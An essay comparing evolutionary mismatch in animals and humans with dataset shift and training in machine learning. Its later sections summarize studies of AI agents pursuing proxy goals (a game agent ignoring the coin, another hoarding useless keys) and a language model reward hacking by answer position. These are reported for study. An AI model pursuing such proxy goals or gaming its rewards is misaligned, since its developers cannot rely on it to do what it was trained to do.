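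A white hare on brown ground is always mismatched in colour, but it seems to be a mismatch in Lloyd and colleagues' sense only where the loss of camouflage harms the hare more than the coat's warmth helps it. Selection favoured the whole winter coat, which provides warmth as well as concealment.

### Beetles on beer bottles

Male *Julodimorpha bakewelli* jewel beetles fly in search of females, which are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing cases. In *Beetles on the bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males trying to mate with beer bottles beside a road in Western Australia. The bottles were short and brown, with rows of small glass bumps near the base that reflected light much as the dimples do.

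Gwynne and Rentz put four of these bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of them had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted bottles. The males stayed until the researchers removed them. Ants were biting one male's genitals, and another male lay dead near a bottle, covered in ants. A wine bottle of a slightly different brown attracted no beetles.

The case is famous, but the experiment was very small. It shows that males approach bottles and waste time on them, sometimes at great risk. Gwynne and Rentz did not measure how many offspring the males lost or whether females went unmated. They also did not vary colour, shine and bumps one at a time, as needed to identify the cue that matters, so the solar panel case is stronger evidence about mechanism.

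Here too, the claim about the past is an inference, because nobody watched selection favour males that flew towards brown, shiny, dimpled things. But males have to find females to reproduce, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had come to prefer these features for some unrelated reason. The error also supports the inference, because the males are responding to features that a bottle shares with a female. We would have no reason to expect such a specific mistake if selection had not shaped their search.

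### Executing adaptations or maximizing fitness

Beetles like these fit the view, which Yudkowsky takes from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that organisms execute adaptations instead of maximizing fitness. Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which was designed to turn screws but doesn't change shape when someone uses it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, taste buds exist because people who liked sugar reproduced successfully, but a taste bud contains only a sensor connected to the brain's reward system. Tooby and Cosmides went further and said that a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

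In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Tim Tyler objected that saying organisms execute adaptations instead of maximizing fitness is like saying the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions instead of looking for the best position. Deep Blue looks for the best position by executing instructions. On this view, organisms maximize their *expected* fitness, and their expectations can be wrong. Doing badly in unfamiliar surroundings is therefore no evidence that an organism isn't a maximizer, just as Deep Blue can lose a game while still looking for the best position.

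Another commenter asked what "expected" could mean for organisms that never think about fitness. Tyler answered that it is enough for them to behave roughly as a maximizer with the same information would. A plant's "expectation" is mostly that the world is like the one its ancestors lived in.

Z. M. Davis replied that the theory, in this broad sense, fits anything an evolved creature might do. Even a person who commits suicide before having children could count as attempting to maximize expected fitness. Read this way, the theory doesn't help predict behaviour, whereas knowing what the person actually wants does. If it instead means that organisms explicitly aim at fitness, Davis considered it plainly false. Tyler answered that illness, injury and misconceptions explain the exceptions, and that exceptions don't make the general rule empty.

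Tyler seems right that failure in a strange environment proves little by itself, since any maximizer with limited information will sometimes fail. But Davis's objection holds unless someone states which environment the expected number of offspring refers to. If it is the present one, the claim is false of the beetles, because a male beside a littered road does not maximize his expected number of offspring by staying on a bottle. If it is the ancestral one, the claim is that organisms do what would have raised fitness there, which biologists can test if they have independent evidence about that environment. That claim is hard to distinguish from the view that organisms execute adaptations. "Maximize" is still too strong, since selection can stop short of the best outcome even in a constant environment.

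The two views predict different behaviour when feedback is available. Deep Blue evaluates each new position, so it can abandon a plan that has started to go wrong. A beetle that could track its own reproductive success in this way would leave the bottle after a few minutes, but the males stayed.

### Contraception and small families

People can track their own reproductive success very well, yet many choose to have few children or none. Those who say that humans don't maximize fitness favour this example. It also avoids a problem that Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, finds in many claims about human mismatch: they show that a modern condition harms health but not that it lowers fitness. Near-sightedness may not reduce the number of children people have if they can get glasses, and breast cancer often develops after a woman has had all the children she will have. Morris also imagines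 a childless woman of 30 who has been sterilized and has no close relatives to help. Her health can improve or decline for decades while her fitness stays near zero. Contraception similarly lowers fitness, often while improving health.

Tyler argued that contraception need not lower fitness. Parents with fewer children can invest more in each, and the children may do better in a competitive society. If that advantage were large enough, small families would leave more descendants in the long run.

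Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They studied about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. People who had fewer children had more successful descendants, by measures such as education and income. The benefit lasted across four generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children, so the larger families still had more descendants. To have as many grandchildren as a couple with four children, a couple with two would need each child to have twice as many children, and nothing close to that happened.

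This is strong evidence that Tyler's suggestion is wrong for twentieth-century Sweden. It doesn't rule out an advantage over a longer period, for instance if wealthy families were much more likely to survive a famine. It also doesn't show that everyone who limited the size of their family was making a mistake. Goodman and colleagues think parents may be responding sensibly to the high cost of raising children who can compete, which is a different goal from leaving many descendants.

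Comparing average family sizes can also be misleading. In a population of stable size, women average about two children who survive to have children themselves, however many they give birth to. Over most of human history the population grew very slowly, so the average cannot have been much higher than two. A modern couple with two healthy children has about as many surviving offspring as a typical ancestral couple, but many modern couples could raise six and choose not to.

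Selection continues in these populations because family sizes still differ and some of the differences are heritable. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong, Michael Frigge and colleagues examined nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the genetic variants associated with longer education had fewer children and had them later, so the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection at the FADS locus* (2023), Iain Mathieson, Felix Day and colleagues studied more than 780,000 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with childlessness or the number of children people have.

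These associations partly reflect the families and societies in which people grow up, and volunteers for genetic studies are not a random sample. Even taken at face value, the Icelandic change is only a tenth of a standard deviation in a century, while birth rates in many countries have halved within a few decades. Genetic change of this kind is far too slow to have caused the fall in fertility, and too slow to reverse it soon.

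Low fertility can be both a shortfall in organisms and a lag in selection. Many people have fewer children than they could, which is a failure only if the standard is fitness. Selection lags because it can act on heritable differences in family size only over generations. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was usually enough to produce children, whether or not people wanted them. Now a desire for children matters more. If differences in that desire are partly heritable, selection should gradually strengthen it, unless contraception, the cost of raising a child or ideas about the right family size change the conditions again first.

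## Is a changed environment like new data or like a new objective?

Hatchling turtles that crawl towards street lamps follow the same rule as their ancestors did, so the change must be in their environment. People who compare evolution with machine learning disagree about whether such a change is like new data or a new objective. Some say it is like giving Portuguese emails to a fraud filter trained on English ones. Others say it is like deciding that the filter should sort emails by length instead. On the second view, selection may never have had one constant objective that its products could fail to meet.

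### Kinds of dataset shift

Let x be an email and y its correct label, "fraud" or "genuine". P(x) is how often each kind of email arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the email. Multiplying them gives the probability of each combination:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference in this joint distribution between training and use. They found researchers using many names for this idea, and sometimes one name for several ideas, so they also proposed definitions for its main kinds.

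In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A filter that learned from office mail may do badly at a school, even though any email that was fraudulent in the office would be fraudulent there too. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not. For example, criminals take over a bank's address, and emails that look just like the old genuine ones are now fraudulent. Both can also change at once, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues then considered impossible to deal with. (These definitions are for problems in which the input determines the label. A disease instead produces its symptoms, and there the counterpart of covariate shift is a change in how common each disease is.)

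In all these cases, the makers still want the filter to catch fraud. The objective hasn't changed, because they score the filter with the same loss function, a formula that turns errors into a number to minimize.

In biology, x can stand for the situation an organism faces and y for the response that gives it the highest expected number of offspring.

| | What changes | Example with turtles |
|---|---|---|
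| Covariate shift | How often animals meet each situation | Storms flatten the dunes, so more hatchlings emerge with no dark shapes behind them |
| Concept shift | The best response to a situation | The brighter side of the beach is now often the inland side |
| New objective | The standard for ranking responses | A breeder keeps only the turtles that crawl inland |

### Hatchlings on a lit beach

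Sea turtles hatch mostly at night, and *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes their attraction to the brighter horizon above the sea as innate. They also crawl away from tall dark shapes, but suppose for simplicity that their only rule is "crawl towards the brighter side". Suppose too that this rule gets 95% of hatchlings to the sea on a dark beach and 40% on a lit one. (Both figures are invented.) If a fraction L of hatchlings emerge on lit beaches, the share that reaches the sea is

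0.95(1 − L) + 0.40L

This comes to 95% with no lit beaches, 67.5% when half are lit, and 40% when all are. The rule stays the same throughout, and so does the standard for judging it, because a hatchling still has to reach the sea to leave offspring.

The lamps therefore look like new data, but the kind of shift they cause depends on what x includes. If x is the whole scene, with its lamps, dunes and waves, they cause covariate shift, because the best direction in any given scene is unchanged and lit scenes have become more common. If x is only which side is brighter, they cause concept shift, because the brighter side used to be the right way 95% of the time and is now right less often. Concept shift seems the better description for an animal that acts on brightness alone.

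Measuring concept shift requires comparing the old P(y|x) with the new one for the same x, but no hatchling saw a street lamp before people built them. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the comparison has no definite answer in such cases, because the old probability of a label is arbitrary for inputs that never occurred. They propose pairing new inputs with nearby old ones and comparing the labels within each pair.

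Turtle hatchlings need to reach the sea whether or not there is a lamp inland. What the result implies for them depends on which scenes count as close. If scenes are compared by the layout of the beach, a scene with a lamp inland is closest to a dark scene with the sea in the same place, so the best direction has not changed. If they are compared by brightness, it is closest to a scene with the sea where the lamp now stands, so the best direction has reversed.

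Results on real beaches are more mixed. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,048 nests in a brightly lit part of Florida from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36%), at least five hatchlings left tracks that strayed from the way to the sea. An average of 54% of the hatchlings at these nests went astray, though 39% of the strays still reached the water.

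Hatchlings went astray more often on nights with less moonlight, perhaps because the moon reduces the contrast between the lamps and the horizon. If that is the reason, the same rule on the same beaches works better on some nights than others, depending on what the hatchlings see. Florida's wildlife agency recommends shielded amber or red lamps, which change the input to the turtles' rule but not the rule itself. The survey did not measure how much the lamps reduce fitness, which would require a comparison with dark beaches and a count of later survivors.

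Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, has a finer list of things that can change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five: where the program starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, what those actions lead to, and what earns a reward. Lamps change what a hatchling observes from a given spot on the sand, and a warmer climate changes what a thick coat leads to. Wibowo and colleagues say that working out which part changed from the program's behaviour alone is still an open problem. Similarly, we can't tell which part changed just from the fact that hatchlings died.

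### A constant cost function

The reader of Fowler's essay who likened environments to training data also likened reproductive success to a cost function that never changes. In this comparison, each generation is one step of training, and its environment is a minibatch, the small portion of data that a program uses for one step. The program adjusts according to the data in each minibatch, so different minibatches can change it in different directions.

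A made-up example shows how much can change while the cost function stays the same. Suppose the best coat is 10 mm thick in a cold climate and 4 mm thick in a warm one, and that a coat of thickness c has a cost of

(c − best thickness)²

Suppose the climate alternates between warm and cold, so that the best value switches between 4 and 10 mm, and the population's average moves halfway to the current best in each period. Starting from 10 mm, the average goes to 7, 8.5, 6.25 and 8.125, and it approaches a steady alternation between 6 and 8. A program that minimized the same formula by gradient descent, using alternating batches of 4s and 10s and a suitable step size, would produce the same numbers.

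The same reader also wrote that repeatedly changing the training data would in effect change the target of optimization. Though it sounds like the opposite view, this fits the example if "target" means the best coat and not the formula. Much of the dispute comes from using "objective" for both.

Some researchers have used this correspondence. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) models a population whose members meet different small environments within a single generation, and treats these environments as minibatches. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) calls selection's failure to prepare for future environments directly analogous to over-fitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to perform well on other data.

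### Going round in circles

Climate changes regardless of how thick animals' coats are, but Fowler's argument concerns the harder case in which the target depends on the population itself. When a ball rolls slowly down a hill, the slope pushes it downhill at every point, so its height always falls and it can never return to a place it has left. Physicists call this kind of force field conservative. The current in a ring-shaped river at a theme park also pushes a float along at every point, but no map of heights could describe those pushes, because the float would have to go downhill all the way round and arrive back where it started. Fowler argued that evolution is like the river and gave the example of side-blotched lizards, whose throat colours replace one another in a cycle.

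If a population truly cycles while outside conditions stay constant, no measure of its make-up, including mean fitness, can rise at every step of its evolution. Such a measure would be higher after a full cycle than before it, but the population is back where it began, so the measure must have the same value.

Evolution may still follow a constant rule for which variants succeed when the environment changes, just as the rules of rock-paper-scissors stay the same however often the winning hand changes.

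Byrnes made this point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent changes at every step of training, so the best way to play changes too, but the objective is always checkmate. AlphaZero ended up playing extremely well instead of cycling through the same strategies. Byrnes regarded this as an interesting observation, not something theory guaranteed.

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) can go in circles. One model produces images, for instance, and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Sometimes the first model finds a single image that fools the second and produces nothing else. The second learns to recognize that image, the first switches to another, and eventually the first returns to the image it started with. People still call this training optimization, even when it fails this way.

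Fowler replied that AlphaZero's training must count as optimization under any reasonable definition, and that a similar process could get stuck in a loop in some other game. The example made Fowler substantially less confident in the original argument. That seems the right response, because the cycles show that evolution need not make lasting progress, and the same is true of self-play training.

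Cycles also have little to do with the failures that started the dispute. Byrnes noted that the human drives for love, friendship and beauty were stable in early human evolution, and nothing suggests that the sweet tooth is cyclical.

### Does the criterion exist before the process?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in the blog series *What is computational neuroscience*, argues that evolution has no criterion until it creates one itself. There was no language before there were speakers, so selection cannot have started out with language as its criterion, although people sometimes say that the human brain evolved for language. Similarly, the eyes of bees and the colours of flowers suit each other, and each set the standard for the other as both evolved.

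Brette grants that survival or reproduction may have been the criterion all along, but argues that this criterion is the same for every species and so can't explain any of the differences between them, such as why people speak and nematode worms don't. He compares this explanation to saying that rich people are rich because they want to be, when poor people want it just as much.

Here Brette disputes the usefulness of a constant criterion, not its existence. In machine learning, too, the same loss function can train one program to recognize birds and another to find tumours. The loss function alone doesn't explain the difference between them; the data do, together with the starting point and the path of training. If environments play the part of data, we should expect reproduction by itself to explain very little about any particular species.

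Brette goes further with a thought experiment about an early Earth where organisms never reproduce but can live indefinitely. An accident makes one of them start to multiply. Its descendants fill the planet, resources run short, and organisms begin to die, all with the same probability. Eventually only reproducing organisms are left, because only they replace their dead. Before the accident, the only standard was continuing to exist, so even reproduction was not always the criterion. A defender of the optimization view could say that the criterion was always to be present in the later population, first by lasting and then by multiplying, but this is so broad that we can infer little from it about what organisms will be like, as Brette predicted.

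### Moths, breeders and birds

Sotala argues that fitness measures only how strongly selection favoured a trait at the time. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factory soot darkened their surroundings. Dark moths were then better hidden from birds and spread, but the light ones came back when the air got cleaner. In Sotala's view, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones, then light ones again.

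He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of an allele for light colour, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder finds all of the first group, 75% of the second and 50% of the third light enough to breed. So 36 + 36 + 8 = 80 moths breed, and the share of the light allele rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, each copy of the light allele leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5.

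Sotala finds it odd to say that the breeder is optimizing the fitness of moths. The breeder wants light moths, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 measure the advantage light moths get. Whatever a breeder selects will have the highest fitness by definition. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting, so Sotala concludes that fitness isn't the target there either.

One commenter replied that causation runs in opposite directions in breeding and in the wild. The breeder first chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to have more offspring. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the colour follows from that.

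If soot blackens the trees, the breeder goes on choosing light moths, but the birds now eat them. The breeder is still selecting for light colour, while predation still favours whichever moths are hard for birds to find. Anyone who knows this can predict which colour will spread on a newly blackened tree, which they could not do from only a list of the colours that selection has favoured so far.

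Sotala's other example is harder to classify. A few bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their neighbours and take over. Once all the bacteria are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote spread. With the toxin gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither spread, and the population is defenceless again. Sotala likened this cycle to training a Go program first to win and then to lose.

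Let x be the kind of neighbours a bacterium has and y the best response to them. Each time the cycle comes round, a bacterium among defenceless neighbours benefits from making the toxin and its antidote, while one among immune neighbours that make no toxin does best by making neither. The change is therefore like new data, because the mix of neighbours, P(x), changes but the best response to each kind, P(y|x), stays the same. A Go program that is suddenly rewarded for losing, by contrast, has a new objective, because it needs a different move in the same position against the same opponent.

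A drawback of this answer is that it relies on putting everything that matters into x. The breeder's taste could go into x too, since the breeder is part of a moth's environment. Then even a breeder who switches from light moths to dark ones gives the moths new data, although the breeding programme clearly has a new objective. So whether a change affects the data or the objective depends on where one draws the boundary of the process that does the ranking. For natural selection, no boundary leaves any influence on reproduction outside the environment, so reproduction remains the criterion whatever happens.

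Sotala also doubts that people have departed far from what selection favoured. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births. In Sotala's view, people inherited a mixture of desires, including desires for sex and children, and have always weighed them against each other according to circumstances.

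His opponent accepts that the desires are old but says that their consequences have changed. Some drives also leave open how to satisfy them. Curiosity and the fear of death had never led anyone to eradicate a disease until people worked out how to eradicate smallpox. Sotala agrees that a drive can stop serving the purpose for which selection favoured it. He rejects only the stronger claim that human behaviour now has nothing to do with that purpose.

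### Are modern people like a model in use?

When engineers test a finished model on new data, they usually test the same model they trained. In the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that modern people are nothing like this, because they didn't grow up in the ancestral environment and then move to one with candy bars. Evolution shaped a genome, which mainly sets up how people learn and what they find rewarding. Each generation then learns its behaviour afresh in its own surroundings.

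Pope describes a way of training AI models that would resemble this more closely:

1. Start with a batch of untrained models.
2. Train them with a reward function F.
3. Score the trained models by a separate criterion C.
4. Adjust F so that the next batch will score higher on C, and repeat.

For people, C is reproductive success and F is whatever the brain finds rewarding. An organism can't learn directly from C, because its descendants appear long after the behaviour that produced them, some after its death. So people evolved built-in rewards for things that usually lead to offspring, such as sex. The taste for sugar is another such reward. A child who grows up with candy bars learns to like them from the beginning, using an old F in a new environment.

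Pope agrees that such rewards can diverge from C in a new environment, but objects that this is a poor guide to AI models that people train directly on the behaviour they want. This is a good objection to many uses of the human example, including claims that people "generalized badly" from the Stone Age.

A sea turtle hatchling has no time to learn from experience which light to follow, because it has to find the sea as soon as it leaves the nest. It inherits a rule that selection acted on directly, and it follows the same rule on artificially lit beaches. Hatchlings are therefore much more like a trained model in use than people are.

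Someone in the discussion with Pope gave a more general reply about proxies, which are things that correlate with the objective during training, as bright light did with the sea. They argued that any process that selects among many possible proxies is likely to end up with one that fails in other environments, whether it selects behaviour directly or selects a reward system that then shapes behaviour. They compared this to drawing curves through a few points on a graph, where countless curves pass through all the points but diverge everywhere else.

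Pope strongly disagreed that direct selection would fail similarly, arguing that the curve a process arrives at depends mostly on how its parameters produce behaviour, and that genes do this very differently from the numbers inside an AI model. The other side answered that most ways of extending a pattern are bad, so we should expect failure unless we have a particular reason to expect success.

The hatchlings show that proxies can fail under a single layer of selection. But we can't infer from them how often this will happen in AI models, where Pope's point about parameters matters most.

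### An agent that ran past the coin

In machine learning, experimenters can set up a proxy on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

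The reward was for the coin in both cases, so only the data had changed. Yet the agent behaved as if it had a different objective. "Objective" can also mean the goal that the product itself seems to pursue. New data can reveal such a goal, which training had hidden here because running right had always led to the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

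Another of their experiments is even closer to the sweet tooth. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues made keys twice as common as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They compare this to evolution themselves, noting that people care more about food and love than about maximizing their descendants.

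Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this kind of shift, in which situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare in training and common in use.

The turtle formula shows why rarity matters. Imagine a better rule that ignores lamps and gets 94% of hatchlings to the sea on any beach. It falls one point short of the old rule on dark beaches because, say, a bigger brain uses energy. It beats the old rule only if

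0.94 > 0.95 − 0.55L

which requires more than about 1.8% of hatchlings to emerge on lit beaches. Before there were lamps, selection would have removed the better rule, and by its own criterion it would have been right to do so.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective itself. They trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again to reach a different one. Afterwards they tested which of two objects each agent went to first, using 276 pairs. Each agent's choices were largely consistent, since scores fitted to some of them predicted its preference in about 90% of the other pairs. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. The mazes were deliberately simple, but the results show that an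 agent's current goals can depend on rewards it no longer gets.

A similar problem can arise in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training answer was right, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. Further training without this bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

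The closest parallel to selection among existing types comes from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

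The model had not lost any ability to answer. Training had only made Alice more common, much as selection in one environment can remove a type that would have done well in another. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built this failure into the model, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The turtle and coin examples show that a process can correctly rank its candidates by one constant criterion and still produce something that does badly by that criterion in new conditions. For this limited purpose, it doesn't matter that one process works through births and deaths and the other by adjusting numbers in a computer.

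Other uses of the comparison need more care because a trained model stays the same until someone trains it again, whereas selection never stops. For the turtles' lineage, a lamp is therefore more training data.

Engineers can also prepare for conditions they expect, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few training levels, whereas selection can only use conditions that some organisms have already met. When organisms are part of one another's environment, as bees and flowers are, selection also changes its own data. Programs that learn by self-play do this too, but programs that learn from a fixed set of photographs don't.

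The comparison is weakest when we assign blame. Langosco and colleagues could say that their agent pursued the wrong goal because they had intended it to get the coin. Nobody intended hatchlings to reach the sea. Their crawl towards the lamp is a failure if we judge it by offspring, but it doesn't go against anyone's instructions.

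## Can selection prepare organisms for environments they have never met?

Selection acts only on what happens to organisms that already exist. Yet some organisms do well in places unlike any their ancestors lived in, as brown rats do in sewers and subway tunnels. Whether selection can produce such success, or it is only luck, depends partly on what counts as doing well.

A trait that evolved in one environment may also work in a new one. Rats eat almost anything, so they could live on kitchen waste without evolving first. A population may instead do badly at first but evolve quickly, as bacteria often do when they meet a new antibiotic. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation evolvability. Parents can also hedge by producing offspring suited to different conditions, so that some are likely to survive if the environment changes.

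In an example with made-up numbers, an annual plant lives where half the years are dry. A seed that sprouts leaves 5 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that stays dormant has an 80% chance of surviving to the next year. If every seed sprouts, the plant dies out in the first dry year, even though each seed leaves an average of 2.5 seeds across wet and dry years. If only half the seeds sprout each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by 2.9 in a wet year and by 0.4 in a dry one. Over one year of each, it is multiplied by 2.9 × 0.4 = 1.16, so the population slowly grows.

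This hedge can also protect the plant from a new threat. If a farmer sprays a weedkiller that kills seedlings but spares dormant seeds, the plant survives because the spray affects it just as a drought would. But the best share of dormant seeds depends on how often droughts come. If three years in four become dry, the same plant loses 81% of its seeds every four years.

### Why selection cannot favour a trait for its future use

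A benefit that has not yet occurred cannot affect how many offspring an organism leaves. So before there were any lamps, selection would have removed a rule for ignoring them from turtle hatchlings if the rule reduced survival or reproduction. If it had no such effect, the rule might have spread or vanished by chance.

A trait that selection favours for one reason can later be useful for another. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment with a yellow fluorescent protein in which strong selection for yellow produced variants that folded more reliably and so tolerated more mutations. When the experimenters then selected for a new colour, these variants evolved it more quickly.

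Selection can better prepare organisms for new environments when change is repeated, because earlier changes have already affected which organisms left descendants. Suppose the environment changes every 30 generations, and each change lowers a lineage's fitness by 10% until it adapts. A lineage that adapts in 2 generations instead of 20 avoids that loss for 18 of every 30 generations, an average advantage of 6% per generation. If the changes come every 3,000 generations, the average advantage is only 0.06%. If the ability to adapt quickly also lowers fitness by 1% in every generation, it gives a net benefit only when changes come more often than once every 180 generations.

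This calculation assumes that a lineage passes on its whole genome together, as bacteria mostly do. In sexual species, recombination soon separates a gene that makes useful mutations more likely from the mutations themselves, so the gene gains little when they spread. Lineages must also differ in how fast they adapt. Jerison, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, studied populations founded by 230 offspring of a cross between two yeast strains and found that the founder's genotype strongly affected how fast a population adapted.

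### Goals made of the same parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used computer simulations to study what kind of repeated change prepares a population for new goals. In one model, the organisms were small logic circuits with four yes-or-no inputs (x, y, w and z) and one yes-or-no output. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. One goal was

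(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Mutations changed the wiring at random, and fitter circuits left more copies, in populations of 5,000 over 100,000 generations.

Some populations had the same goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, but each new goal combined the same sub-problems in a different way. For example, one XOR became an EQ, which is true if both inputs are the same, and later changed back.

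Within a few thousand generations, populations whose goals kept changing could often meet a returning goal in a single generation, with only one or two mutations, even though about half of the 16 outputs had to change. Populations that had evolved under a single goal took about a dozen times as many generations to meet a new one and needed about five times as many mutations. Circuits that evolved under changing goals had a separate block of gates for each sub-problem, and a single mutation at certain positions in the genome could turn a block from XOR into EQ.

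To test whether this was only memory, Parter and colleagues also set goals that no population had met before. They mixed equal numbers of circuits from the two kinds of population and let them compete. When the new goal combined familiar sub-problems in a new way, the circuits with a history of changing goals took over in about 75% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if history made no difference. When one sub-problem was entirely new, they took over in about 70%. The results were weaker in a second model, in which RNA molecules had to fold into a given shape. Molecules with a history of changing goals took over in 68% of runs for new combinations, but had no clear advantage when one part was new.

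Selection made these circuits more evolvable, but a circuit still gave wrong answers when a new goal arrived, and its descendants had to mutate before they did well. Evolvability also had a drawback, since the more evolvable circuits usually contained more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues then kept the goal constant and slightly favoured small circuits, evolvability declined sharply within a few tens of generations.

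### Over-fitting in simulated insects

Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues likened selection's failures in new environments to over-fitting, and asked whether the usual remedies for over-fitting would also help evolution. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another as an insect-like organism develops. Each of the organism's four parts, such as antennae and hindwings, could be present or absent. The researchers selected for only three of eight target insects, favouring each in turn. They then started development from random gene activity to see whether the evolved network would also produce the other five.

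The result depended heavily on how often the target changed during the 24 million generations of each run:

| Generations between changes | Insects that development came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three others from the set |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

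No rate of change produced all eight. When the target changed every 20,000 generations, the insects at first matched both the three targets and the whole set better. Later, their match to the three targets kept improving while their match to the whole set got worse, because the network had begun to reproduce coincidences in the sample. For example, if antennae and hindwings occurred together in all three targets, the network might stop producing one without the other.

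The researchers then tried three remedies from machine learning. Adding small random errors to the targets helped slightly, but only postponed the over-fitting. A fitness penalty for strong connections between genes helped about as much and prevented the later decline. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best, and the network came to produce all eight insects. Such penalties are biologically plausible because cells spend energy making the proteins that regulate genes. But when the penalty was too high, the network learned nothing useful.

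The success of sparse networks may depend heavily on the choice of targets. Antennae and wings varied independently in the set of eight, so having no connections between them helped a network. If hindwings were useful only together with forewings, removing the connection between them could do harm. Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity has to suit the problem.

In their model, a single genotype represented the whole population, so no lineages competed. Mutations persisted only if they raised fitness in the current environment. Repeated selection for current targets can therefore prepare a population for new ones, even if nothing selects for being prepared.

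### Yeast away from home

Real organisms that evolve in one environment often become less fit in others. Biologists grew 20 populations of yeast in each of 11 laboratory environments, which differed in temperature, acidity, salt or sugar. After about 700 generations, they took one strain from each population and tested it in competition with their common ancestor, in its home environment and in others.

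Strains typically improved in the environment where they evolved, and on average they did worse in other environments the more those differed from it. In tests across eight environments, the home environment explained an average of 34% of the variation in how strains did elsewhere, while chance differences in which mutations each population acquired explained 65%. Accounting for common genetic changes raised the share that could be explained to about 60%.

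Some strains were generalists that outperformed their ancestor across a whole range of temperatures, acidities or salt levels. Generalists evolved in almost every environment, although selection had favored performance only in the environment where each strain evolved, so their success in other conditions was a lucky side effect.

Many strains lost 10–40% of their fitness in three of the test environments because the ancestor poisoned them. The ancestor carried a virus that makes a toxin and protects its host against it, and these strains no longer did. The loss of fitness disappeared when they competed against a version of the ancestor without the virus, so the new conditions alone had not made them grow badly.

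Chance may matter less early in adaptation than later. In *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation* (Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), hundreds of yeast populations evolved for 1,000 generations. Populations from the same environment developed similar side effects at first, but these became more varied over time. *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (Udekwu and Marx, 2026) discusses newer work in which the growth of evolved yeast across environments was fairly predictable, apparently because the mutations affected only a few underlying traits. Some of the variation that looks like chance may therefore be predictable once we know which traits matter.

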